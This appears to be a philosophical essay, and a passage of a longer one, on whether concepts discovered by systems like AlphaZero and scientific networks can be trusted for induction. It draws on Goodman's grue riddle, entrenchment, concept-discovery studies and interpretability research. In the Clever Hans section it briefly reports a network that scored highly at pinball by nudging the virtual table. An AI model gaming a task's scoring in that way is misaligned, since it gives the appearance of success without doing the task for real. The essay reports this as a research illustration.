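# When can concepts discovered by superhuman AI be trusted for induction?

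## Goodman's riddle and concepts that nobody has used before

Induction is reasoning from examined cases to unexamined ones. For example, every piece of copper that anyone has tested conducts electricity, so we infer that the next piece will too. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that such reasoning depends heavily on the concepts it uses, and that many definable concepts are useless for it. He first published the problem in 1946 and gave its best-known version, which he called "the new riddle of induction", in his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. People have long used some concepts to make predictions and have never used others. When two generalizations fit the evidence equally well, Goodman preferred the one whose concepts have the longer record of such use.

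Some AI systems use concepts that have no record of past use. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and the networks that scientists train on large sets of measurements may sort cases in ways that no language has a word for. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) applies Goodman's riddle to deep-learning systems, which detect patterns that help them predict but that humans cannot recognize. Buckner asks whether those patterns are real aspects of the world, whether science should rely on them, and how anyone could decide.

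Goodman's new riddle is easy to confuse with an older one from David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that past regularities do not by themselves justify any expectation about the future. Goodman accepted this. In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Scorzato (2025) stresses that Goodman was asking why people treat some conjectures as legitimate and dismiss others that the same data support equally well. So a solution does not have to guarantee that copper will go on conducting. Scorzato notes that even this more modest problem has no widely accepted solution seventy years after Goodman's book, and that many philosophers doubt there is one.

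### Green and grue

A piece of copper that conducts electricity gives some support to the claim that all copper does, but a man in a certain room who is a third son gives no support to the claim that all the men in that room are third sons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* uses these examples to show that grammar cannot explain the difference, since both claims generalize from their instances in the same way. Goodman called a hypothesis "projectible" if its observed instances give reason to expect the same of unobserved cases. The word also applies to predicates, which are expressions such as "green" or "conducts electricity" used in a hypothesis to classify things.

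To show how hard it is to say which predicates are projectible, Goodman made one up. Fix some future time *t*, say the start of 2030. Then "grue" applies to all things examined before *t* just in case they are green, and to other things just in case they are blue. Or, written out:

- *x* is grue = *x* is examined before *t* and is green, or *x* is not so examined and is blue.

Nothing has to change colour for this to work. An emerald that a jeweller looks at in 2026 and finds green is grue, and it will still be both green and grue in 2031. An emerald that first comes out of the ground in 2031 is grue only if it is blue. (Some authors, Dorst among them, use a variant on which a thing is grue *at a time*, and then a thing that stays grue does change colour. The riddle is the same.)

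Now suppose a gemologist has examined 1,000 emeralds, all before *t*, and all were green. Each stone was therefore also grue, so all 1,000 are instances of both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Neither hypothesis has a counterexample. But the first implies that an emerald first examined in 2031 will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue. Replacing blue with red or yellow, or changing *t*, produces any number of other rival hypotheses.

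The usual first reaction is that "grue" cheats, because its definition mentions a date. Rudolf Carnap made a proposal of this kind: predicates fit for induction should be purely qualitative, with no reference to particular times or places. Goodman answered with a second invented predicate:

- *x* is bleen = *x* is examined before *t* and is blue, or *x* is not so examined and is green.

Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen things would need a date to explain the English words:

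- *x* is green = *x* is examined before *t* and is grue, or *x* is not so examined and is bleen.
- *x* is blue = *x* is examined before *t* and is bleen, or *x* is not so examined and is grue.

The two pairs of definitions have the same form. Whether a predicate's definition mentions a date depends on the starting language, so we cannot use the absence of a date to tell good predicates from bad ones unless we have already chosen the language on other grounds.

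Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, reviews two other attempts to break the symmetry. Barker and Achinstein argued in 1960 that one can paint "green" with a single pigment, while a picture of "grue" needs two. Goodman replied that black and white cross-hatching could stand for grue in a single picture. Objecting that nobody represents colours that way appeals to custom, which is Goodman's own answer to the riddle. Jackson proposed a counterfactual test in 1975. If the emeralds in the notebook had not been examined before *t*, they would still have been green and therefore not grue, so Jackson rejects the grue hypothesis. This is closer to how scientists think, but it relies on knowing that an emerald's colour does not depend on when someone looks at it. That is a generalization about *colour*, and a native speaker of grue would not have put it that way. As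 Scorzato points out, Goodman regarded deciding which counterfactuals to accept as essentially the same problem.

### Goodman's solution

Even if nothing in the form or meaning of the predicates separates them, people have used them differently. Goodman bases a rule on that difference, which he applies in steps.

Goodman starts with the hypotheses people have actually projected, meaning those they adopted after some instances had proved true and before anyone had examined the rest. People have projected "all emeralds are green" and many other hypotheses about green things, but nobody outside philosophy has projected any about grue things.

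Goodman then considers only hypotheses that are supported (they have at least one positive instance), unviolated (they have no negative instances), and unexhausted (some of their cases remain unexamined). "All the men in this room are third sons" becomes exhausted once someone has asked every man in the room, since nothing is left to predict. Both emerald hypotheses meet all three conditions today.

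Two live hypotheses conflict if they give incompatible results for some unexamined case, as the emerald hypotheses do for the stone of 2031. Entrenchment is used only to choose between conflicting hypotheses. A predicate's entrenchment is the standing it has from past projections, and when it comes from the predicate's own record, one can call it earned. Goodman also let a predicate inherit standing from a more general one, which matters a good deal for new concepts. He wrote that "not the word itself but the class it selects is what becomes entrenched". French predictions about things that are *vert* therefore add to the record of "green", and a new word for exactly the class of green things would immediately have that whole record.

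In Dorst's statement of Goodman's rule, a hypothesis overrides its rival if its predicate in one position, subject or attribute, is much better entrenched than the rival's, and its predicate in the other position is at least as well entrenched. The emerald hypotheses share the subject "emerald", so they tie in that position. As an attribute, "green" has been projected many times and "grue" never has, so the green hypothesis overrides the grue one.

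Every hypothesis then gets one of three verdicts:

1. It is projectible if it is supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and all hypotheses that conflict with it are overridden.
2. It is unprojectible if it is unsupported, violated, exhausted or overridden.
3. It is nonprojectible if it and some hypothesis that conflicts with it are both supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and neither is overridden.

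The third verdict is for standoffs. The evidence and the record together fail to choose, and neither hypothesis licenses a prediction.

Many readers have found this disappointing. A history of use seems too accidental to be the basis for all inductive reasoning, and citing it seems to describe what people do without justifying it. Dorst replies that this objection mistakes Goodman's aim. Goodman did not think that justifying acceptable inductions was a further task beyond distinguishing them from the rest. On his view, people justify rules of inference by adjusting both the rules and the particular inferences they accept until the two agree, and neither induction nor deduction has a deeper justification.

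Dorst's own objection is harder to dismiss, because it grants Goodman all this. To count past projections of a class, one must know which class the speakers were projecting. But everything to which anyone has ever applied "green" was examined before *t*, and among such things the green ones and the grue ones are the same. Dorst compares the difficulty to a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Their past sums fit both addition and "quaddition", which agrees with addition if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Those sums don't show whether the person should answer 125 or 5 when asked for 68 plus 57, if the answer is to match what they meant all along. Dorst concludes that facts about entrenchment are no easier to discover than facts about which classes matter in nature. If that is right, even the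 record of "green" is less certain than it seems. The rest of the argument here assumes, in Goodman's favor, that the records of familiar predicates are what they appear to be.

### A predicate with no record

To see how the rule applies to a concept that nobody has used in a prediction, suppose a network trained on the light spectra of mineral samples groups some of them by a pattern that no mineralogist has noticed. Call those samples vorn. Suppose also that laboratory staff have tested 500 vorn samples and 500 other samples in a certain acid, and that all the vorn samples dissolved and none of the others did. The hypothesis "All vorn samples dissolve" is then supported, unviolated and unexhausted.

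Suppose first that the vorn hypothesis conflicts with an established one. Every granite sample tested so far has resisted the acid, and then a sample turns up that is both granite and vorn. "Dissolves" and "resists" have comparable records of use, but "granite" has been used for centuries and "vorn" is new. So the granite hypothesis overrides the vorn hypothesis, which becomes unprojectible. This would happen even if the vorn hypothesis were the better guide, and even with 50,000 vorn samples instead of 500.

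Suppose instead that the rival is equally new. A second network, trained separately, might group the samples differently, and its grouping might imply that a certain untested vorn sample will resist. Neither grouping has a record of past use, so neither hypothesis overrides the other. Both are therefore nonprojectible, and we can't use the rule to choose between them.

A hypothesis that conflicts with no other is projectible by default, but Goodman's method can always construct a rival to a hypothesis about a new concept. Suppose a sample counts as "norv" if it is tested before *t* and is not vorn, or is not tested before *t* and is vorn. The 500 non-vorn samples, all of which resisted, are then 500 instances of "all norv samples resist". A vorn sample first tested after *t* is also norv, so this hypothesis predicts that it will resist, while the vorn hypothesis predicts that it won't. Goodman's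 rule favors "green" over "grue" because of their histories of use, but neither "vorn" nor "norv" has such a history. Anyone would call "norv" a silly predicate, yet earned entrenchment provides no basis for choosing "vorn" over it.

Goodman's rule rejects a wholly new concept only when it conflicts with a much better entrenched one. Otherwise, entrenchment gives no reason to prefer the new concept to any contrived alternative. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman acknowledged that a theory based on past use might seem to ban new vocabulary, but he denied that he was proposing such a ban. He wrote that new and useful predicates, such as "is radioactive", keep coming into science and must not be excluded "simply because of their novelty". He also distinguished entrenchment from familiarity. Because he applied entrenchment to classes, an unfamiliar word can pick out a well-entrenched class.

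That last point limits the problem, because if "vorn" turned out to apply to exactly the samples that contain calcite, it would have the record of "contains calcite". *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a study of AlphaZero, uses M for what a machine represents and H for what humans represent. It separates their overlap from M − H, which only the machine represents. Goodman's rule can handle the overlap, so the difficulty is with M − H.

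### How a trained network comes to have concepts

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. An input, such as a photograph or a chess position, goes in as a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies these by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear step (such as turning negative results into zero) and passes a new list to the next layer. The last layer's output is the prediction. Training starts from random weights. A program compares the network's output with the right answer, computes how a small change in each weight would affect the error, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over many examples. The engineers choose the examples and the measure of error, but not what the layers in between compute.

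A network with enough weights can memorize its training examples, so engineers set some data aside and never train on them. Performance on these held-out data shows whether the network has learned something that carries over to new cases. This is a good check, and the standard one, but it doesn't solve Goodman's problem. If the gemologist had held out 200 of the 1,000 emeralds, a system that tracked green and a system that tracked grue would both have scored 100%, because all 200 were examined before *t*.

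The right answers that a network learns from can come from people, as when they label photographs, or from measurements. In self-play they come from the system's own games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero started from random play, knowing only the rules. Its network takes a position and estimates the probability of each move and the result of the game. A search procedure uses these estimates to look ahead and choose moves. The network then trains on the finished games, and the improved network plays the next round. Within 24 hours the system was playing chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go at a superhuman level. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) adds that although the learning method is general, a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero had no human games to learn from, so any groupings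 of positions it formed did not come from a human record, whereas a network trained on labelled photographs starts from human categories.

These groupings are found in the network's activations, the numbers that a layer outputs for a given input. If a layer outputs *d* numbers, they define a point in a *d*-dimensional space, called the activation space or latent space. Inputs that the network treats alike are near one another in this space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of cats, which score high on features like furriness and pointed ears and so form their own region. A feature is a function of the input that the network computes and can use for prediction. A common hypothesis is that many features correspond to directions in the space. If *h*(*x*) is the activations for input *x* and *φ* is the direction for a feature, the projection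 $\phi^{\top}h(x)$ measures how far the point lies along that direction, and so how strongly the feature is present.

The measurement is imperfect because a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions if their directions are less than 90° apart, an arrangement known as superposition. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five features in a plane, their directions 72° apart like the corners of a pentagon. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, projecting onto direction 1 gives 1.31 instead of the true value of 1. The extra 0.31 is interference from feature 2. If both neighbours of feature 1 are present and feature 1 is absent, the projection is about 0.62, which a careless observer could mistake for a weak presence of feature 1. The arrangement works as long as few features are active at once.

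Researchers have not settled how much of what a network represents takes this linear form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, on which linear features are the best representation of all concepts, from a weaker one. There is decent evidence for the weaker version, since simple linear probes find many concepts in many models, and adding a direction to a model's activations can change its behaviour in the intended way. Schut and colleagues, who look for AlphaZero's concepts as vectors in its latent space, call linearity a strong assumption and accept that they may miss concepts that do not fit it.

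A machine concept is an internal state of a trained system that groups cases and guides the system's predictions or choices. It may or may not be a concept in the sense in which people have concepts. In the simplest case it is a direction and a cut-off, so "vorn" could be short for "$\phi^{\top}h(x)$ is greater than 0.8". This makes "vorn" more definite than "green". The network is a fixed computation, so its weights determine whether any possible spectrum, tested or not, counts as vorn, and Dorst's worry about which class past speakers had in mind doesn't apply. But activation space contains infinitely many directions, and each defines a predicate when combined with a cut-off. Knowing exactly which cases fall under a predicate doesn't help us decide whether to predict with it, since "grue" has an exact definition too.

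### Two questions

In Goodman's theory, a concept's record of past use in induction makes it projectible, and anyone can tell whether it is projectible by looking up that record, which he took to be straightforward. Concepts in M − H have no such record, so what makes them projectible and how anyone could tell become separate questions.

A pattern in a scan might reflect a real disease process, and so hold up in every future patient, even if nobody can find this out. Someone who thinks that real processes make concepts projectible must still explain how we can tell which concepts reflect them. Conversely, a long run of correct forecasts might give a hospital good reason to rely on a pattern even if no one can say why it works. Buckner asks both whether the features that deep networks find are real and how we could decide. An argument about one question is easily mistaken for an argument about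 the other, particularly when the evidence is a success rate, which bears directly on whether to trust a concept but only indirectly on what, if anything, makes it deserve that trust.

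## What AlphaZero and scientific networks learned that people had not

"Vorn" is an invented predicate. If people already used every concept inside real networks, M − H would be empty and the problem would stay hypothetical. Early work on AlphaZero made that look possible. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) fitted simple formulas, called probes, to read individual human chess concepts from the program's activations. The probes recovered many of the concepts accurately, although nothing in AlphaZero's training rewarded human-like play.

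A probe can only find the concepts that a researcher thinks to look for, though. The results show that M and H overlap a good deal, and they leave open whether AlphaZero knows anything else about chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched without a list of human concepts. (The work first appeared as a preprint in 2023.)

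### Searching for a concept that has no name

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task and contains nothing irrelevant to it. They represent each concept as a vector in AlphaZero's latent space. To find advanced concepts, they compared two versions of AlphaZero, one rated 75 Elo points higher (enough to score about 61% against the other), and kept the positions where the two disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero presumably acquired whatever explains the disagreement late in its training.

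In each of these positions, AlphaZero's search explores a tree of possible continuations and settles on one line of play. Schut and colleagues contrast this chosen line with one that the search rated lower. Let $z_t^{+}$ be the activations in some layer at step *t* of the chosen line, and $z_t^{-}$ the activations at the same step of the rejected line. They look for the vector *v* that solves

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^{\top}z_t^{+} \ge v^{\top}z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

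So at every step up to depth *T*, the chosen line must score at least as high along *v* as the rejected one. Many vectors satisfy these inequalities, and the method selects among them by keeping the L1 norm $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of *v*, small. This pushes most of the entries to zero, which leaves out irrelevant information.

Suppose a layer outputs only three numbers, and the chosen line exceeds the rejected one by (2, 1, 0) at the first step and by (2, 0, 1) at the second. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities as written, so we also require a gap of at least 1. The vectors (0, 1, 1) and (0.5, 0, 0) both meet these conditions. The first has an L1 norm of 2 and the second has an L1 norm of 0.5, which is the smallest possible. The method therefore picks out the first number, the only one that is higher for the chosen line at both steps.

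The inequality is reversed for plans that work by preventing something. Schut and colleagues drop a pair of lines if the search rated them about equally, since AlphaZero's choice between them may have been arbitrary. They also add rejected lines that branch off from the chosen line a move or two later. The extra inequalities leave fewer vectors to choose from and make the selected vector less likely to mix several ideas.

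A vector could satisfy all these inequalities and still have no effect on how AlphaZero plays. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues checked for this by amplification, adding more of a concept's vector to the activations to see whether the program's moves changed. They used strategic concepts that people had already labelled, for which a researcher can say how the moves should change. The test is therefore a check on the method and supports any particular new concept only indirectly.

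### The two filters

The search produces many vectors. Some stand for familiar ideas and some fit only a single position, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters.

The first filter tests whether a concept can be taught to another network. For each vector, the researchers collected "prototypes", positions where the vector's inequalities hold, and split them randomly into a training set and a test set. The student was the latest AlphaZero checkpoint whose preferred move matched the finished program's in fewer than 20% of cases. They trained it to match the finished program's move probabilities on the training prototypes, then measured how often the two agreed on the test prototypes. For comparison, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student trained on prototypes improved much faster. After 50 passes through a small set of them, it reached a level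 that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

Students taught with prototypes also did better than the comparison students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They may have improved partly because the prototypes are instructive positions in general, and not only because the prototypes share one idea.

The second filter is for novelty. Schut and colleagues first checked whether AlphaZero's games contain anything that human games lack. They ran 17,184 positions from each source through AlphaZero's network and computed the rank of the activations in several layers. The rank is the number of independent directions the activation vectors span, and the researchers treat it as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games. In layer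 23, which belongs to the part of the network that proposes moves, it was 6,771 for AlphaZero's games and 6,544 for grandmasters' games. The layers in between showed almost no difference, so the researchers searched for new concepts in layers 19 and 23.

One possible objection is that AlphaZero's games merely contain more varied positions. Schut and colleagues reply that the raw inputs have a slightly lower rank for AlphaZero (728) than for humans (730). This does not rule out the objection, because rank counts only linear independence. Two sets of positions can have the same rank as raw input while one contains many more combinations of pieces, and the later layers respond to combinations.

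They then scored each concept separately. From each set of games they extracted a list of basis vectors, and they used the first *k* on each list to reconstruct the concept's vector as closely as possible. If $u_i^{h}$ are the basis vectors from human games and $u_i^{a}$ those from AlphaZero's games, the novelty score is

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\|^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\|^2.$$

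A positive score means that human games explain less of the vector than AlphaZero's games do. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, 24 were teachable, and 17 or 18 of those were also novel.

Both sets of basis vectors come from AlphaZero's network, so the novelty score compares how that network represents human games with how it represents its own. It does not measure what human players know. Strong players may understand an idea that seldom reaches the board because their opponents avoid it, and the filter could then pass the idea as new. A pattern may also recur in human games without any player having noticed it. The filter would tend to reject that pattern, although nobody has ever used it to predict anything, and for Goodman's purposes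 it would be as new as any other.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) used probes to look for human concepts, such as control of the centre, in a different chess network, which has 270 million weights and plays at grandmaster level. The probes detected these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but with only between 50% and 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute most to the network's strength. The paper describes the deeper representations as "alien", which is one explanation for the fall in accuracy. The deeper layers may instead still carry the human concepts in a form that the probes miss, or the network may discard those concepts once it has used them. The fall shows that the deeper layers rely on something other than a plain copy of the human concepts, but not what that is.

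### What four world champions learned

In one position that Schut and colleagues found, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king. Most players would press the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook (Rxh5). AlphaZero instead moves the queen to c1 (Qc1) and starts to regroup on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but according to Schut and colleagues it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as piece manoeuvres that span the whole board, and they warn that any label oversimplifies it.

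Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in a test of whether people could learn concepts like this one. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. The grandmasters first tried to solve the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The puzzles were randomly divided between the first and last phases. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

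| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the four improved from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small, because if each concept counts as one observation, these scores cannot give a standard error much below 0.3. The gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero, which is still decent evidence of improvement for such a small study.

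It is less certain what the grandmasters improved at, because the study had no control group for them, although it did compare the student networks with networks trained on random AlphaZero positions. A player who misses all 12 puzzles and then sees 12 strange solutions has an obvious reason to look for stranger moves next time, whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility. They argue that top players are harder to influence in this way because they already look for non-obvious ideas, but they say the size of the effect is unclear. They also mention that some puzzles may have been harder than others. A second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would largely resolve this question. However, there are few players this strong, and Schut and colleagues present the study only as a proof of concept.

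The players' comments give some independent support. They called various ideas "something new", "not natural" and hard to spot even after seeing the solution. On one concept, a grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. Schut and colleagues describe two examples of this concept. In one, the grandmaster chose Be3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first plays Bg5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. Four moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White then stands better because the pawn's move to h6 has left Black's king exposed. If the pawn had not moved, White would be lost. In the other example, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king.

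Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and about sacrifices, so these plans are new mainly in how they combine familiar ideas. Schut and colleagues concede that it is not obvious what the two examples have in common, or what makes them a single concept for AlphaZero. To learn more, they charted how the new concepts relate to ones that people have labelled. The chart links this concept to gaining space and to recapturing material, which fits the examples but does not really define the concept.

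This affects whether teaching can give a machine concept the human record it lacks. A grandmaster who studies a few cases and then relies on the idea in an unseen position has made what Goodman called an actual projection. If enough players did so, the concept would begin to become entrenched in the ordinary way. But Dorst's worry applies to the player, though not to the network's own vector, because the player has seen only four solutions and could have picked up any of several similar ideas from them. If nobody can say what the examples have in common, it is hard to tell whether the resulting record belongs to AlphaZero's concept or to a human approximation of it.

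The first filter also limits what the study could find, because a concept that the student network could not learn never reached a grandmaster. We don't know how many of the discarded vectors were advanced concepts and how many were useless, since the 97.6% figure covers both. The concepts that passed are the part of M − H nearest to human chess, so the ones that would pose Goodman's problem most sharply may have been discarded. Still, the study gives fairly good evidence that M − H is not empty. AlphaZero plays better than any human, some of its plans surprise world champions, and those plans share directions in its latent space that human games account for less well. The evidence that any particular one of the 13 concepts belongs to M − H is weaker.

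### How Go players changed

Human Go players have been learning from superhuman programs on a much larger scale, with no experimenter picking the concepts. AlphaGo, an earlier program from the same company as AlphaZero, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, and Schut and colleagues treat it as a prominent example of knowledge in M − H.

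Two studies of human play afterwards used a superhuman program to judge the quality of human moves, since a weaker judge could not recognize an improvement. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) reports that players adapted to AI, and that being able to observe a program's reasoning seems to improve human decisions. In the chess study, the grandmasters likewise saw AlphaZero's planned continuations as well as its moves.

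*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) reports that human Go moves became more novel as well as better. To test whether players had only memorized the programs' moves, the researchers excluded every human move that matched the AI's best move. The quality of the remaining moves still rose sharply. Memorization would not produce that result, at least not directly, so players probably learned something more general. The study leaves open whether AI caused the novelty and whether the novelty caused the improvement. Other things may have changed in professional Go over the same years, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule them out.

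Using a program to judge moves that people learned from programs is also somewhat circular, because players who copied a program's mistakes would appear to improve. People have found ways to beat superhuman Go programs, so superhuman programs do make mistakes. But they still win nearly all their games against humans, so in most positions closeness to their judgement is a reasonable measure of a move's quality.

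If the more general lesson is right, some machine concepts in Go may already have a record of human use. A professional who adopts a pattern from a program and relies on it in tournament games is projecting it, and thousands of others may be doing the same. But that record is only about ten years old, and the programs' success came first. Players trusted the new patterns because the programs kept winning, not because other people had used them, so their reason was different in kind from Goodman's.

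### What networks find in physical data

Chess and Go have fixed rules, and every game ends with a result. Scientific data are less tidy, and in the clearest cases so far, networks rediscovered concepts that people already had.

Iten and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, built a system called SciNet that must squeeze its data through a very narrow layer. An encoder reads a record of a pendulum's past positions and compresses it into three numbers. A decoder receives those three numbers and a question, namely a future time, and predicts where the pendulum will then be. The pendulum is damped, so its swings die away, and it obeys

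$$m\ddot{x} = -\kappa x - b\dot{x},$$

where *κ* is the spring constant and *b* measures the damping. The position at time *t* is then

$$x(t) = A_0\,e^{-bt/2m}\cos(\omega t + \delta_0), \qquad \omega = \sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{m}-\frac{b^2}{4m^2}}.$$

After training on simulated pendulums, SciNet predicted their positions accurately. The researchers plotted the three numbers it used to encode each pendulum's motion against the spring constant *κ* and the damping factor *b*. One number tracked the damping and another tracked the spring constant, though nobody had given SciNet either concept. The third stayed nearly constant because the predictions required only two.

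The set-up made this easier than it sounds. According to *Physicist's Journeys Through the AI World* (2019), every simulated pendulum had the same mass, starting amplitude and phase. Only *κ* and *b* varied, the first between 5 and 10 kg/s² and the second between 0.5 and 1 kg/s. Any compression that allowed accurate predictions had to retain the information in those two numbers. It could have stored that information in another form, such as *κ* + *b* and *κ* − *b* (ignoring units), which would support exactly the same predictions. SciNet found something close to the physicists' pair because its training also rewarded latent numbers that share as little information as possible, and because *κ* and *b* varied separately in the data. This is a mild version of the grue problem, since predictive success alone did not select the familiar variables and the result also depended on the researchers'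 choices about training and data.

*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) discusses a more demanding example from particle physics. Physicists often give their classifiers derived quantities, such as the mass of a decayed particle, which they calculate from simpler measurements. Baldi and colleagues found in 2014 that a deep network did almost as well with the simpler measurements alone, which suggests that it computed much of the derived information itself. Chang and colleagues tested this more directly in 2018. They trained a network to recognize simulated collisions that produce a hypothetical new particle. When they then reweighted the data so that the particle's mass carried no information, the network did no better than chance. In a second simulation, where the new particle interacted unequally with particles and antiparticles, they also had to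 remove a quantity related to the angles at which electrons and positrons fly apart before performance fell to chance. So the network relied on the information that physicists express with these two concepts.

### Whether these are concepts at all

Boge denies that the networks in these experiments have concepts. He starts from a fairly modest account, in which a concept is a stable but revisable mental representation that its owner can combine with others. For example, a dog may treat one dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and another always as a threat. It seems to represent each dog and each role, and it can recombine these representations. Concepts in this sense also grow, as when a biology student connects the word "epigenetics" to more of the course material.

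Boge thinks networks have "functional concept proxies". An internal state of a network is a functional concept proxy, relative to a set of tasks *T*, if it plays the same causal roles as a concept in every task in *T* but not in some task outside *T*. Whatever tracks mass in the particle network is a proxy for the concept of mass, because it does what a physicist's concept would do when sorting collisions. But the network almost certainly has no representation of particles that scatter and decay, so it would fail at any task that required connecting mass to such particles.

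Much of this is a prediction about what the physics networks would do. Boge's example of an observed failure is a network that generates pictures. Bau and colleagues identified units in it that behaved like a concept of a tree, since trees disappeared from the pictures when they switched these units off. But other units produced streaks and greyish-violet smudges. A person would never learn that a bed goes with a greyish-violet smudge, and Boge concludes that the network had learned correlations among pixels and nothing with meaning.

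Boge calls it a stretch to reply that such networks do have concepts, but ones alien to us. His main evidence is that tiny changes to an image, some invisible to people, can make a network misclassify it completely. He compares this to a wanted man who gets past a police officer by putting on a little make-up. Nobody would explain the officer's mistake by saying he has an alien concept of the man. Boge thinks it simpler to say that the network's activations were correlated with certain patterns of pixels and that the change destroyed the correlation.

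The comparison assumes that the change is small. It is small to a human eye, but it may be large relative to the differences that a network responds to and people can't see. Boge himself cites Ilyas and colleagues, who say that features of this kind are fragile only under "a human-selected notion of similarity". His argument is more convincing about connections than about fragility, because a state that tracks mass but has no links to anything else about particles lacks something that a physicist's concept has.

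For induction, the word "concept" matters less than this dispute suggests. Schut and colleagues call any transferable unit of knowledge a concept, and by that definition AlphaZero has many. By Boge's definition it probably has only proxies, and the grandmasters who learned from it acquired the concepts. Goodman's question applies under both definitions, because a direction in latent space picks out a class of cases whatever we call it. Boge adds the restriction to a set of tasks, *T*. If a proxy can stand in for a concept only within *T*, its success there gives us little reason to rely on it elsewhere, and usually nobody knows in advance where the boundary of *T* lies.

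### Clever Hans and Actually Smart Hans

Clever Hans was a horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof but was actually responding to subtle cues from his trainer. Machine-learning researchers use his name for networks that succeed through features that don't generalize. One such network got superhuman scores at a pinball video game by nudging the virtual table, which would probably have ended the game on a real table.

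Boge describes the opposite case, which he calls the "Actually Smart Hans Problem". A network trained on a vast, poorly understood dataset finds features that do generalize and make it very good at prediction, but they are so unobvious that no researcher has a concept for them. Researchers can use the predictions, but they cannot understand why the network succeeds or build their own theories on what it found. Boge argues that the problem is worse if networks have only proxies for concepts, because a system with real concepts could presumably teach them to us. This argument applies fully to a system like AlphaZero, which outputs only moves and evaluations, and less to systems that can state reasons in words.

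The physics experiments don't contain an Actually Smart Hans, since people already had all the concepts, but Boge uses SciNet to show how such a case could arise. The researchers could interpret SciNet's three numbers only because they knew which variables to plot them against. Iten and colleagues hope that its successors will suggest new formulations of quantum mechanics, for which there would be no known variables to use. Physicists have sometimes managed with results they couldn't yet interpret. Rydberg had a formula for the spacing of spectral lines well before anyone could explain it, and Bohr later said that it had greatly influenced his model of the atom. But that was a single short formula, and Boge expects methods for interpreting networks to help less when a network's success depends on many unfamiliar concepts at once.

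AlphaZero is the closest to a documented case, but it is a mild one, because at least some of its concepts turned out to be teachable and anyone can check a chess plan by playing it out. A researcher with scientific data may have neither advantage. Boge says that catching a Clever Hans requires some insight into the features the network could be using. Researchers lack that insight when the network is an Actually Smart Hans. Both kinds of network would do well on the data at hand, and the researcher would have no concept for what either was responding to.

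## The entrenchment view: new concepts can inherit standing from old ones

Goodman expected science to keep producing new predicates, and he did not think people had to use each one for years before it gained standing. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, he described how a new predicate can gain entrenchment not only from its own record but also by inheriting it from an older, more general predicate. Evidence about related classes can then raise or lower the projectibility of hypotheses that contain the new predicate. This is the most promising part of his theory for machine concepts, because "vorn" might not need its own history of use if related predicates have one.

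### Parent predicates

"Marble in bag B" applies to individual marbles, while "bagful of marbles" applies to classes of marbles, such as the whole contents of bag B or of bag C. Goodman called one predicate a parent of another if it applies to the class of all things the other applies to. So "bagful of marbles" is a parent of "marble in bag B", and "species of bird" is a parent of "raven".

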